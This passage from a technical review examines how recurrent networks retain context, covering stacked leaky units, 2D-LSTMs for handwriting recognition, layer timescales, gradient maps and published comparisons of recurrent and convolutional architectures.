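$$h_t = f\,h_{t-1} + (1-f)\,x_t$$

Leifert and colleagues describe the state of their Leaky cell as a moving average of this kind, whose rate changes from step to step. If $f$ stays at 0.9, the current input has a weight of 0.1, the previous one 0.09, and so on. The weighted average lag is $f/(1-f)$, or 9 steps.

If a second unit with the same gate averages the output of the first, and a third averages the output of the second, their lags add up to 27 steps. After $L$ layers, the weight of the input from $k$ steps ago is

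$$\binom{k+L-1}{L-1}(1-f)^L f^k$$

The binomial factor counts the ways to divide the $k$ steps among the layers, much as the retention weight in an image counts paths.

| Layers | Forget gate in every layer | Mean lag | Weight on inputs more than 20 steps back | Weight on inputs more than 50 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 steps | 11% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 18 steps | 34% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 27 steps | 59% | 9% |

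Every gate in the table implies a timescale of 9.5 steps, but most of the third layer's memory comes from more than 20 steps back. Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) describe the same effect in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. The bottom layer has a fading memory of the input, and the next layer has a fading memory of the bottom layer, so each additional layer reaches further into the past.

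This memory still fades with distance. For three layers, the binomial factor grows only as the square of the distance, so the exponential decay eventually outweighs it, and an input from 200 steps ago has a weight of about 0.00000001. The memory is also blurred, because no single input has more than 2.9% of the weight in the third layer, compared with 10% in the first. Such a stack could keep track of a topic but would be poor at remembering one particular character. The lags also don't add exactly in a real network, which has squashing functions between the layers and gates that vary.

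The gates can differ between layers. If the three layers have gates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, their mean lags are 1, 9 and 99 steps, so almost all of the total lag comes from the layer with the 0.99 gate. The order of the layers does not affect the result, so that layer could be at the bottom of the stack or at the top.

### A step covers different distances in different layers

In networks that read images, the layers also differ in scale. Moysset and Messina (2018), in *Are 2D-LSTM really dead for offline text recognition?*, used a network with three two-dimensional LSTM layers to transcribe lines of text. Between these layers are convolutions, which combine neighboring positions and here also shrink the grid. Two one-dimensional LSTM layers follow, each of which reads the line in both directions. For an image of 1,000 by 128 pixels, the layers compare as follows:

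| Layer | Grid | Distance covered by one step | Horizontal timescale at a gate of 0.9 | Gate values per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 2D-LSTM | 500 × 64 | 2 pixels across, 2 down | 19 pixels | 4,096,000 |
| Middle 2D-LSTM | 250 × 16 | 4 across, 8 down | 38 pixels | 1,280,000 |
| Highest 2D-LSTM | 125 × 4 | 8 across, 32 down | 76 pixels | 256,000 |
| Both 1D-LSTM layers | 63 | 16 across | about 150 pixels | 97,000 |

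A constant forget gate has to be about 0.997 in the lowest layer to keep half of a value over 400 pixels along a row, where only one path exists, but only 0.986 in the highest 2D-LSTM. The difference is larger vertically. Crossing the highest 2D-LSTM from top to bottom takes three steps, so even a gate of 0.5 leaves an eighth of a value that moves straight down. In the lowest layer, the crossing takes 63 steps, and the same gate leaves practically nothing. A threshold such as 0.9 for an "open" forget gate therefore corresponds to a different distance in each layer and direction.

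The lowest layer has a grid of 32,000 positions and 8 cells for each of the four scan directions. Each cell has four gates (input, output and two forget gates), so the layer produces 4,096,000 gate values for one line of text. The middle layer has 20 cells per direction and the highest has 32, and the three two-dimensional layers together produce 5,632,000 values. The language model in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units has 1,300 cells with three gates each, so it would have to process more than 1,400 words to produce as many.

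There are too many values to inspect one by one, and averages are misleading partly because the lowest layer, which has the shortest steps, contributes 73% of the values from the two-dimensional layers. An average over all those values would mostly describe that layer.

### Several routes for the same context

Suppose the network can read a letter correctly only by using a mark 400 pixels to its left. In each two-dimensional layer, two of the four scans move from left to right, one starting at the top and one at the bottom. If the mark is level with the letter, either scan can carry the information. Each of the two one-dimensional layers adds one more left-to-right scan. That makes eight possible routes that stay within one scan of one layer. The information could also travel the first 100 pixels in one layer and the rest in another. Low forget gates in one layer therefore don't rule out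 that the network uses the mark, and high forget gates don't show that the information passes through that layer.

A right-to-left scan can also carry information about the letter to the mark, though it can't carry information about the mark to the letter. The layer above can then combine the two and carry the result back to the letter. Alternatively, scans from both sides can bring the information together at the midpoint, so that no scan in the lower layer has to cover more than 200 pixels.

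A left-to-right scan can use context from the right if the network delays its output. Turek, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Stacked and Bidirectional Recurrent Architectures with the Delayed Recurrent Neural Network*, trained one-directional networks to produce each output a fixed number of steps late, after reading some of the later input. On a language task, this worked about as well as reading in both directions. Handwriting networks may do something similar without an explicit delay. Leifert and colleagues trained theirs with connectionist temporal classification, which rewards the right sequence of letters without prescribing where the network outputs each one. If a network with 16 pixels per position outputs a letter three positions late, a left-to-right scan can take in 48 pixels of what follows.

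Moysset and Messina found some indirect evidence that layers can replace each other in this way. They compared their network, which had two-dimensional LSTMs, with one that had gated convolutions instead. The gated convolutional network's character error rate was about 3 percentage points higher when both networks had a single one-dimensional LSTM layer on top, but only 0.1 points higher when both had five. They suggest that the extra layers helped less where two-dimensional LSTMs could already carry horizontal context.

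That explanation is plausible, but the extra layers also added parameters, which may have helped the weaker network for other reasons. Each version was also trained separately, so the comparison concerns what the upper layers can learn to do and doesn't identify which layer carries the context in any one network.

Redundancy also makes interventions harder to interpret, because if an experimenter closes the forget gates in one layer, another layer may compensate. To block every recurrent route from the left, the experimenter would have to reset both the cell states and the hidden states at some column of the image, in all left-to-right scans of all layers. Only the convolutions, which reach a few positions, could then carry information across that column.

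### Which layers retain information longest

Because of this freedom, experiments are needed to find where trained networks keep distant information. Hermans and Schrauwen trained networks with five layers of tanh units, without gates, to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. They then ran a network on two copies of a passage that differed in one character, and measured how long each layer's state differed between the two. In a network where every layer fed the output directly, the three lowest layers lost the difference very quickly, and only the top two kept it for longer. In an untrained network, the layers varied far less in how long they kept the difference, so the pattern was mostly a result of training.

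In a second network, only the top layer fed the output, and the top three layers all kept the difference for a very long time. Hermans and Schrauwen attribute this to their training method, which added the layers one at a time, so each middle layer was the top layer for a while and could learn long memory then.

Some of those three layers may not store the information themselves. Information in these networks moves between layers only upward, so if a difference lasts longer in the fourth layer than in any layer below it, the fourth layer must be storing it. But if the difference lasts equally long in three layers, the lowest may be the only one storing it, while the other two differ only because their input does.

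Hermans and Schrauwen also replaced the first 100 characters of a passage with unrelated text, returned to the original, and recorded how much worse the predictions were from then on. Both deep networks took longer to recover than a single-layer network with about as many parameters, which suggests that they relied on a longer stretch of text. For the network in which every layer fed the output, they then gave the output the disturbed state of one layer and the undisturbed states of the others. The results largely confirmed the order of the layers, and they are better evidence of use than the results of the changed-character test, which measured only retention.

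In one example, the top layer strongly raised the score of a closing parenthesis throughout a 296-character parenthetical phrase, which was longer than the 250-character training sequences. The effect ended as soon as the parenthesis closed. However, the network couldn't handle nested parentheses, and it stopped predicting a closing one whenever a sentence ended inside the phrase, so the memory was not a general counter of open brackets.

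Chien and colleagues found a similar order in networks with gates. When they swapped the text before a shared passage, the cell states in the second layer of their word-level LSTM took longer to become similar again than those in the first. In a three-layer character-level LSTM, the third layer took the longest. They compared cell states, so their measurement included stored values even when the output gates were closed.

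In *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021) examined DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition network with two convolutional layers followed by five bidirectional LSTM layers. They presented segments of speech to the network, each in two different contexts. A unit's *integration window* was the shortest segment for which its responses in the two contexts reached a correlation of 0.75 at some moment. The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer to 592 in the last LSTM layer. In an untrained network, the medians for the five LSTM layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training shortened the windows in the lower layers and lengthened them from the third LSTM layer upward.

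The untrained network has as many layers as the trained one, so stacking alone doesn't produce the long windows. Lag accumulated across layers could still matter after training. Forget gates typically start near 0.5, where an averaging unit adds only one step of lag, and layers with higher gates would add more. A 592-millisecond window also covers speech before and after a given moment, so neither direction of the network needs to retain all of it.

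When Keshishian and colleagues stretched the speech by 20%, the windows grew by only about 4% in the first LSTM layer but by about 17% in the third. The windows in the higher layers thus seem to follow the length of sounds and words, as Tallec and Ollivier's time-warping argument would predict for gates that respond to the input. But a purely convolutional network also developed longer windows in its higher layers, and its windows also stretched somewhat with the speech, so neither the longer windows nor the stretching is specific to gates.

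Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Various Length Dependence by Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, limited the memory of one layer at a time. They trained a two-layer network without gates, in which each unit fed back only to itself, to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100. They took smooth, continuous unit activity as a sign of long memory, and both layers showed it without extra limits. When they capped the first layer's feedback weights at 0.9, which leaves less than 0.003% of a value after 100 steps, the second layer was largely unaffected. When they capped the second layer instead, the first layer lost its long memory too. They concluded that long dependencies tend to settle in the layers near the output.

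This is the weakest of the four results, because the task favors selecting in the first layer and storing in the second. A network has to pick out the marked numbers before it can add them. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report how well the capped networks could add, so the first layer may have lost its long memory only because training failed.

These experiments used different methods but broadly show that in trained networks, earlier input affects the higher layers for longer. This is consistent with the more saturated gates that Karpathy and colleagues recorded in the upper layers of their LSTMs. But the pattern also appears in networks without gates, and none of the experiments involved a network that scans images in two dimensions. The higher layers of such a network have a coarser grid, so they could cover long distances with lower forget-gate activations than the layers below.

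### A stack rewritten as one layer

The division into layers is itself partly a matter of description. Turek and colleagues proved that a stack of $k$ recurrent layers is equivalent to a single layer that contains all the units of the stack and produces its output $k-1$ steps later. For three layers, the recurrent weights of the single layer are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_h^{(1)} & 0 & 0 \\ W_x^{(2)} & W_h^{(2)} & 0 \\ 0 & W_x^{(3)} & W_h^{(3)} \end{pmatrix}$$

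The diagonal blocks $W_h$ are the weights within each original layer, and the blocks $W_x$ below them are the weights from one layer to the next. At each step, the second group of units takes as input the first group's output from the previous step, and the third group takes the second group's output in the same way. The third group therefore runs two steps behind the input but otherwise computes exactly what the third layer did. The proof also extends to LSTMs.

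This doesn't contradict the finding that higher layers have longer memories. The groups remain, so one can restate the finding as a claim about units further from the input. But passing information up to the next layer is no longer distinct from passing it to other cells in the same layer. The connections between layers have become feedback through the hidden state, and the product of forget gates leaves out that feedback.

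A single layer can also contain a hidden stack. In an ordinary one-layer LSTM, training can fill any block of the recurrent weight matrix, so some cells may process the output of others even though no one has labeled them as separate layers. As a small example, one unit in the model of Lakretz and colleagues steers the gates of two number units in the same layer.

Even the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which revealed slow directions in the sentiment networks, can miss memory of this kind. Rewritten as a single layer, the three averaging units with gates of 0.9 have the matrix

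$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are all 0.9, so the usual formula gives a timescale of 9.5 steps, the same as for each gate. But if the state of the first unit changes by 1, the third unit doesn't change at the next step. The effect then grows, peaking at 0.29 after 19 or 20 steps before it fades. To find this delayed effect, one has to raise the whole matrix to the power of the number of steps.

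## Gradient maps and architecture comparisons in two-dimensional networks

A stack of two-dimensional layers can carry the same context along many routes, so some researchers have tested the network as a whole. One method is to calculate how strongly an output responds to each pixel of the image. Another is to replace the two-dimensional layers, train the new network from scratch and compare error rates.

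### The derivative of an output with respect to the image

Suppose a network gives some label the score $o_{x,y}$ at one point of an image. The effect of a slight change in the pixel $p_{x',y'}$ on that score is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial o_{x,y}}{\partial p_{x',y'}}$$

The Jacobian from input to output contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input pixel. By the chain rule, each derivative is a sum over all routes from the pixel to the output. The sum includes routes through the cell states, whose strength depends on the forget gates, but also routes through hidden states, across all scan directions and between layers. The Jacobian can therefore reveal memory that the gates do not, such as the lag that builds up across stacked averaging units.

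Alex Graves explains how to calculate these derivatives in his book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The method runs the network on an image, then runs the backward pass used in training, starting from a single output instead of the prediction error. The resulting signal at each pixel is proportional to the derivative. For a line of text 1,000 pixels wide and 128 high, one backward pass covers all 128,000 pixels, while changing the pixels one at a time would take 128,000 runs.

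However, a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, so a latch that holds one bit with its forget gate closed would barely show up on a gradient map.

Saturated units distort the map in a similar way. During backpropagation, each gate and each squashing function multiplies the gradient by its slope, which is close to 0 when the unit is saturated. Suppose the score for a letter is $\tanh(3m) + 0.1\,l$, where $m$ is a distant mark and $l$ is a pixel of the letter, and both are 1. Erasing the mark lowers the score by 0.995, while erasing the pixel lowers it by only 0.1. But the derivative is 0.03 for the mark and 0.1 for the pixel, so the pixel looks about three times as important on the map. The mark's derivative is small because the mark has already pushed the tanh close to its maximum.

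Sensitivity to an input also doesn't show that the input is informative. Graves warns in his book that a network may be very sensitive to a pixel that never changes, such as one in the corner of images with a fixed background, because a change there would be unexpected. He also describes a bidirectional network that read handwriting from pen movements. The derivatives of one output with respect to the inputs stayed large for about 100 steps before and after that output, and they were larger for the pen's horizontal position than for its vertical position. Graves attributes the difference to the smaller variance of the horizontal input after scaling, and cautions that it doesn't mean the network used the horizontal position more.

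The derivative also doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a distant smudge that makes the network misread a letter can look the same on the map as a distant stroke that helps the network read it.

### The 2007 map of a handwritten digit

Graves and colleagues included a map of this kind in the 2007 paper that introduced multidimensional networks. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, to label each pixel as background or as part of a particular digit. The network had no recurrent layers above its four directional LSTM layers. For an image of an 8, they plotted the size of the derivative of one output with respect to every input pixel. The output was sensitive to pixels across the whole image, especially those along the digit's outline.

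In the book, Graves added that the high sensitivity to the very corners is irrelevant because those pixels are black in every MNIST image. Some of the most distant responses on the map are therefore not evidence of useful context.

The network's accuracy is better evidence that it benefited from context. A white pixel can look the same in an 8 as in a 3, so the network couldn't have labeled 99.5% of the pixels correctly by looking at each one alone. But the distances are short. With both forget gates at 0.5, near their usual value at the start of training, 15% of a value would still reach a point 13 pixels to the right and 13 down, roughly the distance from the center of the image to a corner. The network could therefore use context from a whole digit without unusually high forget gates, and the map is little evidence of how far such a network would carry context along a line of text 1,000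 pixels wide.

Graves and colleagues also compared their multidimensional network with a convolutional one. The convolutional network misclassified slightly fewer ordinary digits (0.9% compared with 1.1%) but many more warped digits (11.3% compared with 6.8%). Neither network had been trained on warped digits. This suggests that the multidimensional network was more robust to distortion, which is a different advantage from longer memory.

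### Replacing two-dimensional recurrence with convolutions

In *Are Multidimensional Recurrent Layers Really Necessary for Handwritten Text Recognition?* (2017), Joan Puigcerver replaced multidimensional LSTMs with convolutions followed by one-dimensional LSTMs, and argued that long-range dependencies in two dimensions may not be essential for accurate transcription. The new design also needed significantly less computer memory, according to *A Computationally Efficient Pipeline Approach to Full Page Offline Handwritten Text Recognition* (2019).

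Puigcerver's instructions for reproducing the results, *Step-by-step Training Guide Using IAM Database*, describe a network with five convolutional blocks and five bidirectional LSTM layers. The network's character error rate on IAM, a collection of handwritten English, is 5.8%, or 4.4% with a separate language model.

Although this network has no two-dimensional recurrence, it has access to two-dimensional context. The convolutions reduce a line 128 pixels high to 16 rows, and each point in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of 54 × 54 pixels. The network then joins the 16 rows of each column into one vector. The first LSTM layer therefore receives the full height of the line at every step and carries information along the line in both directions. The low error rate shows that a network can be accurate without two-dimensional recurrence, but not that distant parts of the image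 are irrelevant, because every output can still depend on all of them.

Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues defended multidimensional LSTMs in 2019 because a layer with four scan directions gives every cell access to the complete surrounding context. This argument concerns capacity, and Puigcerver's LSTM layers also have access to the whole line. Unlike Puigcerver's network, though, a multidimensional network can combine distant information in its lower layers, before the image has shrunk.

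### Moysset and Messina's comparison

Moysset and Messina replied to Puigcerver and others in 2018. They objected that earlier comparisons had used relatively easy datasets and had tended to use modern training techniques only on the new networks. They trained all their networks the same way and tuned none of them.

Their 2D-LSTM network had 836,000 parameters. Its closest competitor, with 799,000, used gated convolutions and had one-dimensional LSTM layers only at the top. They also tested a larger 2D-LSTM network with 3.3 million parameters and Puigcerver's network, which had 9.6 million. The character error rates on the validation sets were as follows:

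| Dataset | Gated convolutions | 2D-LSTM | Larger 2D-LSTM | Puigcerver's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMES (French handwriting) | 4.00% | 3.32% | 3.14% | 2.90% |
| IAM (English handwriting) | 6.18% | 5.41% | 5.40% | 4.62% |
| MAURDOR (varied French handwriting) | 11.80% | 10.10% | 8.81% | 9.24% |
| READ (historical pages) | 10.40% | 7.97% | 7.71% | 7.83% |
| MAURDOR (French print) | 1.58% | 1.59% | 1.59% | 1.64% |

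Of the two smaller networks, the one with 2D-LSTM layers did better on all four handwriting datasets but not on print. Moysset and Messina concluded that these layers help more when the images are noisy, for example because the paper has aged or parts of neighboring lines are visible. This holds for the absolute differences in error rate, but less clearly for the relative ones. The 2D-LSTM network made 17% fewer errors on RIMES, 12% fewer on IAM, 14% fewer on MAURDOR handwriting and 23% fewer on READ, so the relative improvement was distinctly larger only on the historical pages of READ.

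Moysset and Messina also looked for the pattern within the MAURDOR handwriting. After training on 8,000 random lines, the 2D-LSTM network made 19% fewer errors than its competitor on the easiest lines and 10% fewer on the hardest. They suspected that the lines they had selected as hard tended to be short, where a few mistakes produce a high error rate and there is less context to use.

The two larger networks are hard to rank. Puigcerver's did better on the two easier handwriting datasets, while the larger 2D-LSTM, with about a third as many parameters, did slightly better on the two harder ones. But each network has only one result per dataset. In the experiments by Leifert and colleagues, changing only the starting weights could shift the error rate by several percentage points, so the 0.12-point difference on READ is weak evidence that either network is better.

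How a network is trained can matter as much as its architecture. Moysset and Messina trained Puigcerver's network without the batch normalization and data augmentation used in the original training. Its error rate on the IAM test set was 7.73%, compared with 5.8% in Puigcerver's guide. Their 2D-LSTM network had an error rate of 8.88%, which is closer to the retrained network's result than that result is to Puigcerver's. A model trained with *PyLaia*, the successor to Puigcerver's toolkit, had an error rate of 8.44%.

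### Whether distant context explains the advantage

If the 2D-LSTM network did better because it used distant context along the line, its advantage should be larger on longer lines. Moysset and Messina divided the MAURDOR handwriting by the number of characters in each line:

| Length of line | Gated convolutions | 2D-LSTM | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 characters | 17.1% | 15.0% | 2.1 |
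| 8 to 19 characters | 13.9% | 11.5% | 2.4 |
| More than 19 characters | 11.7% | 10.2% | 1.5 |

The advantage did not grow with length, and it nearly disappeared when both networks had five one-dimensional LSTM layers at the top. The simplest explanation for both results is that the 2D-LSTM layers provided context from a few letters away, which even short lines contain and additional one-dimensional layers can also provide. The 2D-LSTM layers may also have helped through extra processing unrelated to distance.

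The comparison by line length doesn't test the use of vertical context, but another experiment suggests that it may matter. Both networks normally kept only the strongest value of each feature across the vertical positions before passing it to the one-dimensional layers. When Moysset and Messina kept the values from all positions, the error rate of the 2D-LSTM network fell from 10.10% to 8.93%, while that of the other network barely changed (11.80% to 11.73%). The change increased the number of parameters in each network by about half, so size alone doesn't easily explain why only one of them improved much. The 2D-LSTM layers may have produced useful information about vertical position that was lost when only the strongest values were kept.

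Some of the context might also have been linguistic. A recurrent network can learn which letters tend to follow each other and use this to guess an unclear one. Moysset and Messina therefore added separate language models to all the networks. On the MAURDOR test set of modern French handwriting, the best language model corrected most of the additional errors made by the smaller network without 2D-LSTM layers, reducing the difference between the two smaller networks from 1.78 percentage points to 0.25. On READ, the difference fell from 2.43 to 0.83 points, but the 2D-LSTM network still made 20% fewer errors. These results don't prove that the 2D-LSTM layers had learned about language, because a language model can also correct purely visual mistakes.

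The amount of training data had a larger effect than any of these changes:

| Training lines | Gated convolutions | 2D-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.70% | 69.74% |
| 4,000 | 32.37% | 33.85% |
| 8,000 | 24.34% | 21.25% |
| 16,000 | 14.18% | 12.51% |
| All (about 24,000) | 11.80% | 10.10% |

Moysset and Messina attribute the poor result with 2,000 lines to overfitting. They think a network that can use more context has more opportunities to learn accidental patterns from a small dataset. But an error rate of 69.74% could also mean that the network had barely learned to read. An overfitted network would do well on its training lines, but they did not report the error on those. Unstable cells could also have disrupted training, since Moysset and Messina do not mention using any of the stabilized designs.

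### What their gradient maps show

To explain why 2D-LSTM layers help, Moysset and Messina calculated gradient maps for three networks: one with only convolutions, the one with gated convolutions and one-dimensional LSTMs, and the one with 2D-LSTMs. They chose a character, such as "L", and started the backward pass from the outputs for that character at all horizontal positions at once. If $o_t$ is the output for "L" at position $t$, the map shows

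$$G(x,y) = \left|\sum_t \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial p_{x,y}}\right|$$

Moysset and Messina published maps for two images. In the first, the purely convolutional network responded only to the area around the letter "A", while the two networks with LSTM layers also responded to other parts of the word. In the second, the 2D-LSTM network responded mainly to an "L" and to the "i" after it, which helps rule out a "U". The map for the network with one-dimensional LSTMs was more diffuse. They suggest that 2D-LSTMs in the lower layers can locate objects more precisely and therefore cope better with noise.

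Because the maps sum derivatives over positions, they do not isolate the context of any single output. In a network where each output depends only on the pixels at its own position, the "i" can still appear on the map because the output for "L" at the position of the "i" depends on it, even though the output for "L" at the position of the "L" does not. Derivatives with opposite signs can also cancel in the sum, which would hide a real influence.

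Saturation might cause some of the differences between the networks. If the outputs are probabilities, their slope is close to 0 wherever the probability of "A" is close to 0. A network whose probabilities are close to 0 everywhere except at the letter would have a bright spot only there, as the convolutional network did. A wider response in another network might then mean only that its probabilities at other positions are not as close to 0.

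Even if Moysset and Messina's interpretation is right, the second map is evidence only of nearby context, since the "L" and the "i" are adjacent. They did not measure how far the responses extended in either image. One could measure this by starting the backward pass from a single position, averaging the derivatives by distance over many lines, and comparing the result with that of an untrained network. Blocking the backward signal at one layer's recurrent connections, while leaving the forward pass unchanged, would show how much of the derivative depends on that layer's memory. Detecting the effects of larger changes would still require swapping distant parts of the image, as Chien and colleagues did with text.

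### Evidence about the gates themselves

Neither Graves and colleagues nor Moysset and Messina recorded gate values. The 2007 paper by Graves and colleagues includes pictures of hidden activations from a network that identified textures in computer-generated scenes. The pictures show one unit from each of the four layers, and two of these units masked off parts of the image. These activations combine the cell state with the output gate, so the forget gate values can't be read from them.

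The infinite cell states that Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues encountered indirectly show that the forget gates summed to more than 1 at many points. A cell can add at most 1 to its state at each point, so if its forget gates never summed to more than 1, the state could reach little more than 1,000 on a line of 1,000 by 128 pixels. Even with both gates fully open, the state needs about 128 steps to exceed the largest number that the common 32-bit format can represent.

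High forget gates were a sign of failure in this case, because they let the cell state grow so large that its contents no longer reached the rest of the network. Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues found that a stabilized cell, a slight variant of LeakyLP, was crucial for reproducing the best published results.

### Networks without recurrence

In *Have convolutions already made recurrence obsolete for unconstrained handwritten text recognition?*, Coquenet, Soullard and colleagues (2020) removed the one-dimensional LSTMs as well. Their starting network, with convolutions and two bidirectional LSTM layers, had a character error rate of 6.88% on RIMES, compared with 19.03% without the LSTM layers.

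Removing the layers also reduced the network from 4.1 to 1.5 million parameters, so the increase should not be attributed entirely to lost memory. Coquenet and colleagues then designed a larger convolutional network, with 6.9 million parameters and no recurrence, that reached an error rate of 10.03%. It recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy and trained in 10 hours instead of 47. Its gates only select features and do not carry memory from one step to the next. Removing them raised the error rate only to 10.33%.

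Coquenet and colleagues also tested whether recurrence helps with noise by adding the printed lines of notebook paper to the images. The error rate rose by about 2.5 percentage points in both networks. This result does not support the idea that recurrence in general protects against noise, but it does not directly test Moysset and Messina's explanation because the recurrent layers were one-dimensional. Adding artificially altered training images reduced the convolutional network's error rate more (from 10.03% to 8.73%) than the recurrent network's (from 6.88% to 5.94%). Coquenet and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network needs more examples because it is worse at using context.

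Other networks without recurrence soon did better. *OrigamiNet* (2020), a fully convolutional network that reads whole pages, had the lowest error rates published at the time on two handwriting benchmarks, including IAM. *Pay Attention to What You Read* (2020) also reported a record on IAM with a system designed to avoid recurrence. These results show that accurate handwriting recognition doesn't require recurrent memory, but they don't show how much distant context it requires, since deep convolutional networks and attention can also connect distant parts of an image.

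Retsinas, Nikolaidou and Sfikas (2024) describe networks with convolutional and recurrent layers as the traditional approach to handwriting recognition and transformers as the more recent one. According to *Boosting CNN-based Handwriting Recognition Systems with Learnable Relaxation Labelling* (2024), recent leading systems use attention to handle long-range context. Toolkits such as Teklia's *PyLaia* still support recurrent networks.
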